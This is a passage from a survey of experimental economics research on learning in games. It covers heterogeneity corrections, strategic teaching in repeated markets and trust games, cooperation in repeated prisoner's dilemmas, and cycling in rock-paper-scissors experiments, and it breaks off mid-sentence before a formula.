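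Short records make it hard to estimate each player's parameters separately. Wilcox instead recommended treating the parameters as random draws from a distribution. For each player, the researcher calculates how likely the whole record is at every possible value of λ and averages the results over the distribution. The researcher then estimates only the mean and spread of λ, rather than a separate value for each person. Rutström and Wilcox used this method and also gave each player a random leaning towards one action. Wilcox found that this kind of method can greatly reduce the bias even when it assumes the wrong distribution.

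The earlier findings in favor of reinforcement learning are therefore weaker evidence than they seemed. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) left most of this literature out of their survey, *Learning and Equilibrium*, mainly to save space but also because of Salmon's and Wilcox's results.

Correcting for differences between players does not always change the conclusion. In the online chapter *Application: Experience-Weighted Attraction*, Bland reanalysed an experiment by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) in which people played a four-action version of rock-paper-scissors for up to 80 rounds. With one set of parameters for everyone, the estimate of δ was 0.007. When all the parameters could vary between players, the average δ rose, as Wilcox's argument predicts, but only to 0.072, which is still very close to reinforcement learning.

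Two features of the reanalysis may keep the estimate low. The model starts every player with equal attractions to all four actions and includes no lasting personal preferences, so someone who likes playing rock could look like a reinforcement learner. Bland's code also keeps each player's λ below one, although the chapter describes a distribution with no upper limit, so the model may understate how much players differ in precision.

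### Fitted models against human opponents

Even a well-estimated model may respond to opponents differently than people do. Shachat and Swarthout tested this in the 2008 version of *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*. They estimated a reinforcement model and EWA on games between humans, then programmed computers to play against people using the estimated rules.

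New pairs of subjects first played each other for 23 rounds. The experimenters then replaced each person's opponent with a program for the rest of the session, without telling the subjects. The programs had been updating their scores from the start, so those scores already reflected the humans' play when the programs took over. If a model described people perfectly, its play against a human would look the same as another human's.

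One of the two games was zero-sum, and in equilibrium both players choose Left two thirds of the time. In the other, each player could take a safe payoff of 1 or gamble on 2 or 0. Reinforcement programs played both roles in both games. EWA programs played only the zero-sum game, because a few human pairs in the other game had settled into long runs of the same choices, which gave EWA a likelihood of zero.

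People mostly played the same way against programs as against other people, but the programs played differently from people. When two humans played each other, how often one chose Left did not predict how often the other did. When a program played a human, its frequency of Left usually changed linearly with the human's, in the direction of the best response. This relationship was statistically significant in four of the six combinations of game, role and program.

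These adjustments were too small to increase the programs' earnings. The programs did not earn significantly more than humans had earned in the same position in any of the six combinations, and they earned significantly less in two. One person took the safe payoff every time, so the program's best response was to gamble every time and earn 2. It gambled in only about 70 per cent of rounds, so it averaged about 1.7.

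The EWA program did badly as the column player in the zero-sum game for a similar reason. Its opponents played Left less than two thirds of the time, which made Left the better reply. EWA played Left more than half the time, but usually less than two thirds, because it started by playing both actions equally often. Its expected earnings would have been higher if it had played Left at the equilibrium rate regardless of what its opponent did.

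People appear to respond less often but more strongly. In an earlier experiment by Shachat and Swarthout (2004), people played the zero-sum game against programs with fixed probabilities. They began moving towards the best response when the program's frequency of Left was more than about 15 percentage points from equilibrium, and many ended up choosing the best response every time. In a 1972 experiment by Fox, the average share of best responses rose slowly to about 75 per cent over 200 rounds. This rise could have come from everyone learning gradually, or from people switching abruptly at different times.

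A rule with long memory and logit choice can follow such an average closely and still misrepresent the individuals. Shachat and Swarthout thought this helped explain Nyarko and Schotter's results, because stated beliefs allow a player's choice probabilities to change sharply from one round to the next. In a further experiment, reported in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon collected additional data to get around the weakness of the usual tests and found support for the idea that subjects switch decision rules during a session.

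## Teaching and cooperation with a fixed partner, 2002 to 2024

A player with a fixed partner may deliberately deviate from the best response to influence the partner's later choices, which economists call strategic teaching. Noisy best-response rules treat every deviation as some kind of mistake.

Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 109 minus total output, and each unit costs 1 to make. In equilibrium, each produces 36 and earns 1,296 per round. One firm, the learner, follows the Cournot rule. If the other, the teacher, raises its output to 54, it earns only 972 in that round. The learner then cuts its output to 27, and from then on the teacher earns 1,458 per round. Two such rounds make up for the 324 it gave up.

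The teacher's best response to 27 would be 40 or 41, which earns 1,640 for one round. By staying at 54, the teacher breaks the Cournot rule in the same direction every round and each time earns 182 less than the best response would. A researcher who fitted a logit rule with Cournot beliefs to these choices would estimate a low precision, although the teacher is choosing carefully.

### Players who expect others to learn

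Camerer, Ho and Chong (2002), in *Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games*, added forward-looking players to experience-weighted attraction. Some players in their model are adaptive and learn as in basic EWA. The others are sophisticated, meaning that they forecast what everyone else will do, including how the adaptive players will adjust, and respond to that forecast. If a sophisticated player believes that a share θ of the others are also sophisticated, the expected payoff of action a is

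$$E(a)=\sum_b\left[(1-\theta)\,P_A(b)+\theta\,P_S(b)\right]\pi(a,b).$$

Here P_A is the probability that an adaptive player chooses b in the next round, and P_S is the same probability for a sophisticated player. The logit rule turns the expected payoffs into choice probabilities. If everyone is sophisticated and believes that everyone else is too, all players respond noisily to correct forecasts, which gives a quantal response equilibrium.

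In the guessing game, sophisticated players make the numbers fall faster. Suppose the target is two thirds of the average and the last average was 36. Adaptive players move towards 24, the number that would have won. A sophisticated player who expects the others to choose 24 picks 16. This player thinks only one round ahead and is not trying to teach anyone.

A teacher also counts later payoffs. In round t of a game that ends in round T, a farsighted player compares plans for all the remaining rounds and values each plan at

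$$E_t(a_t)+\sum_{v=t+1}^{T}\kappa^{\,v-t}\,E_v(a_v \mid a_t,\dots,a_{v-1}).$$

The weight κ discounts later payoffs. Each later expected payoff depends on the player's own earlier actions, because adaptive opponents will have learned from them. When κ = 0, the player is myopic again.

Repeated trust games give players a reason to teach. A borrower meets a series of lenders, each of whom decides whether to make a loan, and the borrower then repays it or keeps the money. Suppose the borrower earns 10 without a loan, 60 by repaying and 150 by keeping the money. In the last round, a borrower who cares only about money always keeps the loan, so getting that loan is worth 140 more than not getting it. With one more lender to come, repaying costs the borrower 90 now. With κ = 1, repaying is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the last loan by more than 64 percentage points. A smaller effect is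 enough when many lenders remain. Entry games have the same structure. An established firm may lose money by fighting one new rival to discourage the next.

Camerer, Ho and Chong found that their extended model described and predicted behaviour better than purely adaptive EWA in guessing games and repeated trust games. *Strategic Teaching and Equilibrium Models of Repeated Trust and Entry Games* (2002) covers about 25,000 observations from 28 sessions of eight-round trust and entry games. Some borrowers repay because they are honest, so the researchers first used one-shot games to measure how many people behave honestly or aggressively with nothing to gain later. The teaching model fitted only modestly better than quantal response equilibrium.

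That modest gain is weak evidence against teaching, because long-run players also look ahead in the equilibrium model. The two models differ mainly in how the short-run players learn. Subjects' stated beliefs were very accurate but correlated only weakly with the teaching model's estimates of those beliefs, so people may have formed their forecasts in some other way. Chong, Camerer and Ho (2005) later estimated, in *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, that most long-run players in these games were sophisticated and that short-run players became more so with experience.

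### People against learning programs

Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2005), in *Rage Against the Machines*, tested whether people could exploit a learning rule. Subjects played the two-firm market described above for 40 rounds against a computer program. They knew they faced a program, but not which of five rules it followed. One program used the Cournot rule and another used fictitious play. The imitation program copied whichever of the two outputs had earned more in the last round. The reinforcement program used Roth and Erev's rule but also strengthened nearby outputs. The trial-and-error program changed its output in steps of 4, continuing in the same direction if its profit rose and reversing if its profit fell. The reinforcement program was already random, and the other four also included some random variation.

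Most of the 681 people took part over the internet, where the only reward was a place on a public list of high scores. Fifty of them played in a laboratory for money. The table shows average outputs for the main internet sessions and the profits these outputs would give if both sides produced them in every round.

| Program | Subjects' output | Program's output | Subjects' profit | Program's profit |
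|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cournot rule | 52.0 | 27.8 | 1,467 | 784 |
| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | 1,381 | 957 |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | 1,321 | 865 |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 | 1,179 | 887 |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | 613 | 640 |

Over the whole experiment, subjects earned about 1,112 per round, less than the 1,230 they would have earned at the overall average outputs, because outputs varied. First-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 against the Cournot, fictitious-play and trial-and-error programs. They earned less than half as much against the imitation program, and an amount in between against the reinforcement program. People who came back for another game earned more, and on average they exceeded the equilibrium profit against the Cournot and fictitious-play programs.

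The most successful subject against the Cournot program chose an output of 55 in all 40 rounds. Another did almost as well by repeating a cycle of four outputs. Without the program's random variation, the cycle works as follows.

| Subject's output | Program's output | Subject's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

When the subject produces 108 units, the program produces nothing for a round and then gradually increases its output. This cycle earns an average profit of 1,520, compared with 1,458 from producing 54 units every round. Dürsch and colleagues calculated that the best possible cycle earns 1,522. The subject wrote "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

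Nine of the ten highest scores came from games against the reinforcement program, but those scores depended heavily on luck. The top scorer averaged 2,117 per round because the program happened to settle on outputs around 10.

The imitation program resists this treatment because it never cuts its output in response to a rival that produces more. Suppose both sides produce 36 and the subject moves to 54. The subject earns 972 and the program 648, so the program copies the 54 and both then earn nothing. If the subject accepts the follower's role and retreats to 27, the best response to 54, the subject earns 729 and the program earns 1,458 and stays at 54. The program did not do well in absolute terms, though. Its profits fell over the session along with its opponents', and the fictitious-play program earned more, over 1,000 per round once play had settled.

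High output alone is poor evidence of teaching. Subjects produced about as much against imitation, where teaching doesn't raise profits, as against fictitious play, where it does. Laboratory subjects also produced less on average when they earned money according to their profits (42) than when they received a fixed fee and competed only for a high score (48). Some of the aggressive play may therefore have come from competitiveness or carelessness. The constant output of 55 and the four-step cycle are better evidence, because they closely match the Cournot program's weaknesses.

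People were also less aggressive towards one another than towards programs. In an earlier experiment with a similar market, human pairs produced about 9 per cent less than the equilibrium output, whereas subjects facing programs produced 33 per cent more. Best response and fictitious play were among the worst descriptions of how people played against programs, but among the best for human pairs. People can exploit a simple learning rule, but this does not mean they often try to exploit each other.

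Teaching also makes economic value harder to interpret, because the measure counts only the gain from better choices in the current round. Dürsch and colleagues found that, by this measure, their subjects would have gained substantially from following the advice of best response or fictitious play. But a teacher who followed the advice and cut output from 54 to 40 would soon lose the advantage, because the Cournot program would raise its own output to 34 in the next round.

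### Learning which plan to use

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave each player 25 points for mutual defection and R points for mutual cooperation, where R was 32, 40 or 48. If only one player defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Defecting earns more in the current round whatever the partner does, so the Cournot rule and fictitious play prescribe defection in every round, whatever happened earlier.

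After each round, a computer decided at random whether the match would continue. The probability of continuing was either 1/2 or 3/4, and both it and the payoffs stayed the same throughout a session. When a match ended, players got a new partner. The 266 students at New York University played between 23 and 77 matches each.

Because a match may continue, a player can choose between plans instead of single actions. One plan is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last choice. Another is to defect every time. Suppose R is 40 and the continuation probability is 3/4, so a match lasts four rounds on average. The table shows a player's expected total.

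| Own plan | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 160 | 87 |
| **Always defect** | 125 | 100 |

If b is the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, a player gains an average of 35b − 13(1 − b) points by choosing tit-for-tat instead of always defecting. Tit-for-tat is therefore the better plan when b is above 0.27. The next table shows this threshold for all six treatments and the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round of a match.

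| Continuation probability | R | Tit-for-tat is better if b exceeds | Cooperation, first match | Cooperation, all matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | never better | 34 | 10 |
| 1/2 | 40 | 0.72 | 54 | 19 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 0.38 | 57 | 39 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.81 | 34 | 26 |
| 3/4 | 40 | 0.27 | 37 | 61 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 0.16 | 57 | 85 |

The threshold predicts what people learned to do much better than it predicts how they played their first match. In the three treatments with thresholds below one half, opening cooperation rose from 47 per cent in matches that began in the first ten rounds of a session to 71 per cent in those that began in rounds 111 to 120. It fell from 31 to 22 per cent in the two treatments with higher thresholds, and from 29 to 6 per cent where tit-for-tat was never better. But in three of the nine sessions with low thresholds, cooperation was lower in the last match than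 in the first.

Subjects were also 7 to 34 percentage points more likely, depending on the treatment, to start a match by cooperating if their previous partner had done so. In most treatments, they were also more likely to start by cooperating if their previous match had been long, though this effect was smaller. Both findings suggest that people were estimating how much they would gain by trying to cooperate.

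Dal Bó and Fréchette described this learning with a noisy belief model. Each subject holds a belief about how common tit-for-tat is and updates it from partners' opening moves by weighted fictitious play. The subject then chooses between the two plans based on their expected payoffs plus random shocks, which can shrink with experience. In the example above, a subject who remembers only the last partner expects to gain 35 points from tit-for-tat if that partner opened with cooperation, and to lose 13 otherwise.

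Restricting the model to two plans was reasonable, because they accounted for about 80 per cent of the data late in the sessions. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated the parameters separately for each subject, which avoids the bias from pooling different players. But they had to leave out the fifth of subjects who always made the same opening move.

In this model, players learn only whether a plan that rewards cooperation is likely to be profitable, in much the same way as they learn in a one-round game. They do not work out how each action will change their partner's beliefs, so any foresight comes from the plans themselves.

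### Predicting cooperation before a session

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder (2024) tried to predict cooperation in a session without using any choices from that session. They combined 103 sessions from a survey of the field (earlier draft: *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) with 58 newer ones, for a total of 232,298 choices by 2,612 people. After the opening round of a match, behaviour was similar across treatments. Players cooperated 97 per cent of the time if both had just cooperated, about 32 per cent if only one had, and 5 per cent if neither had.

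The model therefore fixes those later reactions and lets only the opening move change with experience. To compare games, it rescales payoffs so that mutual cooperation pays 1 per round and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then earns 1 + g and a lone cooperator loses l. If w is the continuation probability, the margin in favour of cooperation is

$$m = w-\frac{g+l}{1+g+l}.$$

This is zero when a player who expects half of all partners to always defect, and the other half to cooperate until someone defects, is indifferent between these two plans. The probability of opening with cooperation is

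$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\left[-(-0.268+1.291\,m+e)\right]} .$$

The term e stands for experience and starts at zero. After each match, the model adds 0.182 times the player's total payoff to e if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts the same amount if the player opened with defection.

When g = l = 2 and w = 0.8, m = 0 and 43 per cent of players cooperate in the first round of their first match. If a player and a partner both cooperate for five rounds, the player earns 5, e rises to 0.91, and the chance that the player cooperates at the start of the next match rises to 66 per cent. If the player instead defects while the partner cooperates, and both then defect for four rounds, the player earns 3 and that chance falls to 31 per cent.

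In this form of reinforcement learning, players have no beliefs about their partners and do not intend to influence them. But they reinforce an opening move according to the payoffs of the entire match, including those that result from the partner returning cooperation. They can therefore learn to give up some payoff early to earn more over the match without understanding why this works, so cooperation by experienced players is not in itself proof of deliberate teaching.

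The table gives each method's typical error, in percentage points, in predicting a session's average cooperation. For the first column, the researchers fitted each method to some sessions and tested it on others. For the second, they tested it on groups of treatments they had left out of the fitting. For the third, they fitted it to the first halves of some sessions and predicted the second halves of others.

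| Method | Other sessions | New treatments | Second halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 | 26.4 |
| Linear regression on m | 13.7 | 16.0 | 16.8 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 | 14.8 |

The learning model's lead in the first column is not statistically significant. The lead was clearer when the methods had to extrapolate. For new treatments, the model was significantly better than every alternative except the best machine-learning method, where the difference just missed significance. It beat them all for second halves. The machine-learning methods had only 161 sessions to learn from, so the result may not hold for much larger datasets.

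A version of Dal Bó and Fréchette's belief model had a typical error of 13.8 points in the first test, about the same as the regression. A reinforcement model that also chose between fixed plans had a typical error of 13.2 points, so most of the improvement to 11.7 came from replacing fixed plans with probabilistic reactions. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder did not test beliefs combined with such reactions, so the belief model's larger error is weak evidence against belief learning.

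Their simulations also show how much can depend on chance. In one of Dal Bó and Fréchette's treatments, with R at 48 and a continuation probability of 1/2, the margin m is 0.11. After 10,000 simulated matches among 14 identical learners, cooperation in the middle 90 per cent of sessions ranged from 0 to 79 per cent. A few lucky or unlucky early matches can change how much a whole group later cooperates, so a handful of sessions may misrepresent such a treatment. Identical learners within a group can also end up behaving very differently because their experiences differed, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in character.

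### Separating teaching from error

Comparing fixed with random matching is one way to detect teaching. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite an experiment by John Duffy and Jack Ochs in which cooperation increased with experience when partners stayed together but not under random matching. Efforts in the minimum-effort game likewise rose only in fixed pairs. However, past choices predict a partner's next choice better when the partner is fixed, so people who only learn from past choices, without trying to teach, could also behave differently under the two kinds of matching.

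Choices that sacrifice immediate payoff early in a match reveal more about players' motives if they vary with what they might achieve. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, players who had just cooperated with a defector cooperated again 31 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent after both had defected. Defection is the myopic best response in both situations, so a constant error rate would make the two rates equal. Errors that depend on payoffs could explain the gap only if cooperating sacrificed much less payoff after the first outcome than after the second. A more natural explanation is that players hoped to restore cooperation, although some may just have been forgiving.

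Teaching a partner has no value in the final round, when there is no later play to influence, so games with a known end provide a further test. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas that ended at random with games of the same expected length whose last round was known, and found more cooperation when the end was uncertain. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people in games with a known end came to cooperate conditionally up to a certain round and then defect. Neither a constant error rate nor an unconditional liking for cooperation explains why they stopped at that point. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience. This suggests that people learned from earlier partners how long cooperation was likely to last, rather than working out the whole match in advance.

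## Cycles and instability, since 2005

Stochastic fictitious play predicts that in some games whose only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, players' choice probabilities will circle the equilibrium indefinitely. An experiment can refute this prediction without fitting any parameters. Cycling should be more likely at higher stakes, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts the same play at any stakes, and quantal response equilibrium predicts that play moves closer to Nash equilibrium as pay rises.

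The prediction depends on the balance between payoff differences, which push players towards the current best response, and noise, which pulls their choice probabilities back towards even odds. In these games the best response keeps changing. When the precision λ is low, noise dominates and play settles at a quantal response equilibrium, but above a critical value of λ, play cycles. Higher pay acts like a higher λ, so it can make play cycle in a game where it would otherwise settle.

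### Fixed pairs in two small games

In *A Simple Test of Learning Theory*, Engle-Warnick and Hopkins (2006) tested this at CIRANO, a research centre in Montreal, with games related to Shapley's 1964 example. In their unstable game, both players had the same table of own payoffs.

| Own choice | Opponent plays Left | Opponent plays Centre | Opponent plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0 | 108 | 324 |
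| **Centre** | 432 | 0 | 108 |
| **Right** | 108 | 405 | 0 |

The best response to Left is Centre, to Centre is Right, and to Right is Left. In the stable game, one player kept this payoff table and the other did best by matching the opponent's choice. This is a rescaled zero-sum game, in which stochastic fictitious play converges.

The 128 subjects played 100 rounds in fixed pairs. They could see the full history of play but not their opponent's payoffs, which made collusion harder. High pay was about 1.8 times low pay. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins calculated that the unstable game would produce cycles only if λ was above 0.0125 at low pay or 0.007 at high pay. Estimates from an earlier experiment, converted to the same scale, ranged from 0.010 to 0.021, so only the high-pay version was likely to be unstable for similar subjects.

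The table shows the percentage of choices in the unstable game.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 28 | 33 | 39 |
| Low pay | 29 | 36 | 35 |
| High pay | 31 | 35 | 34 |

Average play was also close to equilibrium in the stable game, with one exception. At equilibrium, players who had the table above would have chosen Right 48 per cent of the time in that game, but they chose it only 34 or 35 per cent of the time.

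These averages are weak evidence that people played the equilibrium. If two players in the unstable game start on different actions and both follow the Cournot rule, they cycle through six pairs of choices and use each action a third of the time. At high pay, the observed averages are closer to one third each than to the equilibrium. But the averages are evidence against fictitious play with equal weights, because under that rule they should have kept swinging, and they were fairly steady after about 25 rounds.

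The order of the choices was more informative, as subjects played each action more often when it was the best response to the opponent's previous choice. At low pay in the unstable game, they played Centre, the best response to Left, 36 per cent of the time overall but 51 per cent after the opponent had played Left. The other two best responses became more common by 8 or 9 percentage points. This pattern appeared in every treatment, and at high pay it was at least as strong in the stable game as in the unstable one.

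Only the trend over time favoured the theory. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins computed a chi-squared statistic for each pair, which averages about 4 when two players choose independently. In the high-pay unstable game, it rose from about 4 in the first half of the session to about 9 in the second. In the stable game it fell slightly at both levels of pay, but at high pay it was still about 10 in the second half. Engle-Warnick and Hopkins reconciled the results with stochastic fictitious play by arguing that very noisy players with short memories could produce cycles in both games.

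### The average of an endless cycle

A better test needs a game in which cycling changes the average of choices as well as their order. Michel Benaïm, Josef Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins supplied the theory in 2009. When weighted fictitious play diverges from equilibrium, beliefs approach a closed path called a Shapley polygon. The average of play along this path, called the TASP ("time average of the Shapley polygon"), can be far from the Nash equilibrium.

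*Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) used rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action called Dumb. The table shows a player's own payoffs, in experimental francs, in the unstable version of the game.

| Own choice | Opponent plays Rock | Opponent plays Paper | Opponent plays Scissors | Opponent plays Dumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 90 | 0 | 120 | 20 |
| **Paper** | 120 | 90 | 0 | 20 |
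| **Scissors** | 0 | 120 | 90 | 20 |
| **Dumb** | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

In the stable version, a win with Rock, Paper or Scissors pays 150 instead of 120 and a tie pays 60 instead of 90. The payoffs for a win and a tie add up to 210 in both versions, so expected payoffs are the same whenever opponents use Rock, Paper and Scissors equally often. The two games therefore have the same Nash equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time and each other action one sixth of the time. They also have the same quantal response equilibrium at each value of λ, in which players choose Dumb between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

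If everyone in the unstable game follows weighted fictitious play without noise, play settles into a cycle. Everyone plays Rock until beliefs put about 69 per cent on Rock, 23 per cent on Scissors and 8 per cent on Paper. Rock and Paper then both pay 90, so everyone moves to Paper, and later to Scissors and back to Rock. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) calculated the beliefs at which play switches, which are the corners of the polygon, in an earlier draft of *Testing the TASP*.

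By the time play moves from one corner to the next, the weight on everything before the run has fallen to one third. With γ = 0.8 this takes about five rounds, so a full circuit takes about 15. If fictitious play weighted all past rounds equally, the runs would keep growing, as in Shapley's game, and average play would never settle. Under weighted fictitious play, the circuits stay the same length and average play approaches one third each for Rock, Paper and Scissors, with no Dumb. Players on this cycle tie with one another and earn 90 francs a round, twice the equilibrium payoff.

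With logit choices, the cycle appears only if λ is above about 0.17. The theories then make different predictions about Dumb.

| Theory | Unstable game compared with stable game | Effect of higher pay |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | No difference | None |
| Quantal response equilibrium | No difference | More Dumb in both games |
| Stochastic fictitious play, λ above 0.17 | Less Dumb | Less Dumb in the unstable game, more in the stable game |

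In the main experiment, 144 subjects played 80 rounds in groups of 12, with opponents drawn at random each round. They stated their beliefs before every round and afterwards saw how many people in the group had chosen each action. One hundred francs were worth $2 in the low-pay condition and $5 in the high-pay condition. The next table shows the percentage of choices that were the action Dumb.

| | Low pay | High pay |
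|---|---|---|
| Unstable game | 36.8 | 26.3 |
| Stable game | 42.0 | 37.8 |

Players chose Dumb least often in the high-pay unstable game, as the learning theory predicts. The difference in Dumb's frequency between the two games was statistically significant at high pay but not at low pay. Higher pay had no significant effect on the estimated long-run frequency of Dumb, and in the stable game the change was in the opposite direction to that predicted by both the learning theory and quantal response equilibrium. The support for the learning theory therefore comes mainly from comparing three sessions of one game with three of the other.

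In a second set of sessions, Cason and colleagues ran six more groups for 160 rounds, all at high pay. The estimated long-run frequency of Dumb was about 32 per cent in the unstable game and 56 per cent in the stable one, again a significant difference. Neither form of equilibrium explains this difference.

The learning theory does not fully explain it either. Dumb became more common over the main sessions in all four treatments, and it did not fall towards zero in the unstable game in either version of the experiment. The estimates of λ for whole treatments were between 0.010 and 0.015, less than a tenth of the critical value. At such low precision, the large-population theory predicts the same play in both games. Simulated groups of 12 began to cycle at a somewhat lower λ, which narrows the gap slightly. The weight on foregone payoffs in these data was near zero, as Bland's reanalysis also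 found. This suggests reinforcement, but simulated reinforcement learners played Dumb 30 to 35 per cent of the time in both games.

The stated beliefs are better evidence that learning caused the difference. From the first half of the session to the second, the average size of belief changes fell by 20 to 27 per cent in three treatments. It fell by only 2 per cent in the high-pay unstable game, as would be expected if beliefs settled less easily there.

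Subjects' choices also followed their stated beliefs, but only weakly. In the unstable game, they chose Dumb 41 per cent of the time when it was the best response to those beliefs, and 26 per cent of the time when it was not. Against average play in the high-pay sessions of this game, Dumb would have earned about 66 francs a round and the next best action, Rock, about 59. So in the treatment where play came closest to the TASP, subjects could have earned more by playing Dumb more often, which may also be why Dumb slowly became more common.

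### Measuring cycles in populations

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no fourth action to reveal a cycle, so researchers have to look for cyclic movement directly. They can plot the population's choices as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents everyone choosing the same action. One method is to draw a line outwards from the equilibrium and count how often the point crosses it in each direction. Random movement should produce about as many crossings one way as the other.

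Xu, Zhou and Wang (2013), in *Cycle frequency in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, found persistent cycles in twelve groups of six people. The average frequency was 0.029 ± 0.009 cycles per round, or about one cycle every 34 rounds. Under the Cournot rule, each player chooses the best response to the last opponent's choice. If players meet in pairs, the number who play Paper then equals the number who played Rock in the round before, and likewise for the other actions. A group would therefore complete a cycle every three rounds, more than ten times as fast as observed.

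Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, also observed cycles under random pairing. They varied the payoff for winning and found that neither the direction nor the frequency of the cycles was sensitive to that payoff. This is hard to reconcile with the learning theory, in which the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors is unstable only if a tie pays more than the average of a win and a loss. Wang, Xu and Zhou proposed instead that players' chances of changing their action depend on whether they won, lost or tied the last round. They calculated that such responses could earn individual players more than the equilibrium strategy does.

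How quickly players can change their choices also matters. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) had groups of eight play in continuous time, with each person playing against the whole group. A coloured map on the screen showed how much each choice would currently earn. When players could change their choices only slowly, the group's choices moved in distinct cycles whose size, frequency and direction were consistent with standard learning models. When they could change instantly, the cycles were faster and more erratic.

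In the theoretical equations, a population's choices change gradually. The slow treatment made subjects adjust gradually too, so the design may partly explain why their cycles were smooth. But slow adjustment alone does not determine which way people move. As in Montreal, average play was fairly close to Nash equilibrium, although Cason and colleagues found that the TASP accounted for some regularities that the equilibrium did not.

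Cason and colleagues also ran control sessions in ordinary rounds and reported weak cycles or none. Wang, Zhu and Xu disputed this in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013). They corrected what they called two mathematical mistakes in the counting method and moved the line through the whole triangle instead of keeping it fixed. They found significant cycles in all the treatments with ordinary rounds. The slow cycles that Xu, Zhou and Wang measured make it plausible that such cycles exist and are easy to miss.

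Another measure does not depend on where a line is drawn. Let x and y be the shares of the group choosing two particular actions, each minus its equilibrium value. The measure for round t is

$$L_t = x_t\,y_{t+1} - y_t\,x_{t+1},$$

which is twice the area of the triangle formed by the equilibrium, the present point and the next one. It is positive for movement in one direction round the equilibrium and negative for the other. Suppose that in a group of six, three play Rock, two Paper and one Scissors, and then one person moves from Rock to Paper. With x for Rock and y for Paper, the measure is 1/6 × 1/6 − 0, or 0.028. The reverse switch gives −0.028. Averaging over many rounds cancels most random movement and leaves any cycle. Physicists call a similar quantity angular momentum.

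Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Experiment of Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game*, used this measure in 16 six-person sessions of 1,000 rounds each. Action 2 earns 1 point against action 1, action 3 earns 1 against action 2, and action 4 earns 1 against action 3. Action 1 earns *a* points against action 4, and every other combination earns nothing. The table shows the average measure for three pairs of actions.

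| Actions | a = 1/4 | a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.0046 | 0.0070 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.0021 | −0.0024 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.0004 | −0.0006 |

The replicator equation, which describes the average movement under reinforcement learning, predicts that the measure for actions 1 and 3 changes sign between the two games and that the measure for actions 2 and 4 is zero in both. The data match both predictions. Wang and colleagues also tested two equalities between other pairs, but these add no independent support. The four shares always sum to one, so both equalities must hold if the measure for actions 2 and 4 is zero.

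The size of the cycles was harder to predict. Simulated players following the replicator equation produced cycles less than a tenth as large as people's for actions 1 and 2, while an adaptive version of the equation produced cycles more than ten times as large as people's. Simulations with noisy best responses came closest, producing cycles roughly half to double the observed size for the first two rows of the table.

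### Long-run sorting in market-entry games

Learning theory also predicts that some groups will stop moving, but a short experiment can end before this happens. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, studied groups of six who repeatedly chose whether to enter a market. Staying out paid 8 dollars. If m people entered, each entrant earned

$$8+2(2.1-m)$$

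dollars. Two entrants earn $8.20 each, but three earn only $6.20. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, exactly two people enter and four stay out. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone enters with probability 0.22.

Both reinforcement learning and stochastic fictitious play predict that the group eventually sorts itself into regular entrants and people who stay out. If one person happens to enter more often, the others gain by entering less, which makes entry more profitable for the first person, so a small difference between players grows. But the process can be slow, because entering and staying out pay almost the same near the mixed equilibrium.

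Each of the nine groups played 100 rounds. In three of the groups, players could see what everyone else had done. One of these groups settled for good in round 54 and another in round 85, while the third was fully sorted only from round 63 to round 69. The other six groups, whose members had less information, were not fully sorted in the last ten rounds, although some came close.

In all three information treatments, individual entry rates were closer to the mixed equilibria than to the sorted one in the early rounds, but closer to the sorted one by the last ten. A shorter experiment would therefore have supported the wrong equilibrium. Some earlier experiments lasted only 20 rounds, and others changed the market's capacity during the session, so they could not have shown whether groups would eventually sort themselves.

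### Best-response cycles and convergence in simulations

Laboratories can test only a few games for this long. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) used simulations to study how often learning settles in games in general. They began with a version of the Cournot rule in which two players take turns choosing the best response to each other's last choice. Depending on where they start, the players reach either a pure-strategy equilibrium or a closed loop of best responses.

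For each game, Pangallo and colleagues counted the actions per player that belong to such loops, C, and the pure-strategy equilibria, n. Their forecast of how often learning fails to settle is

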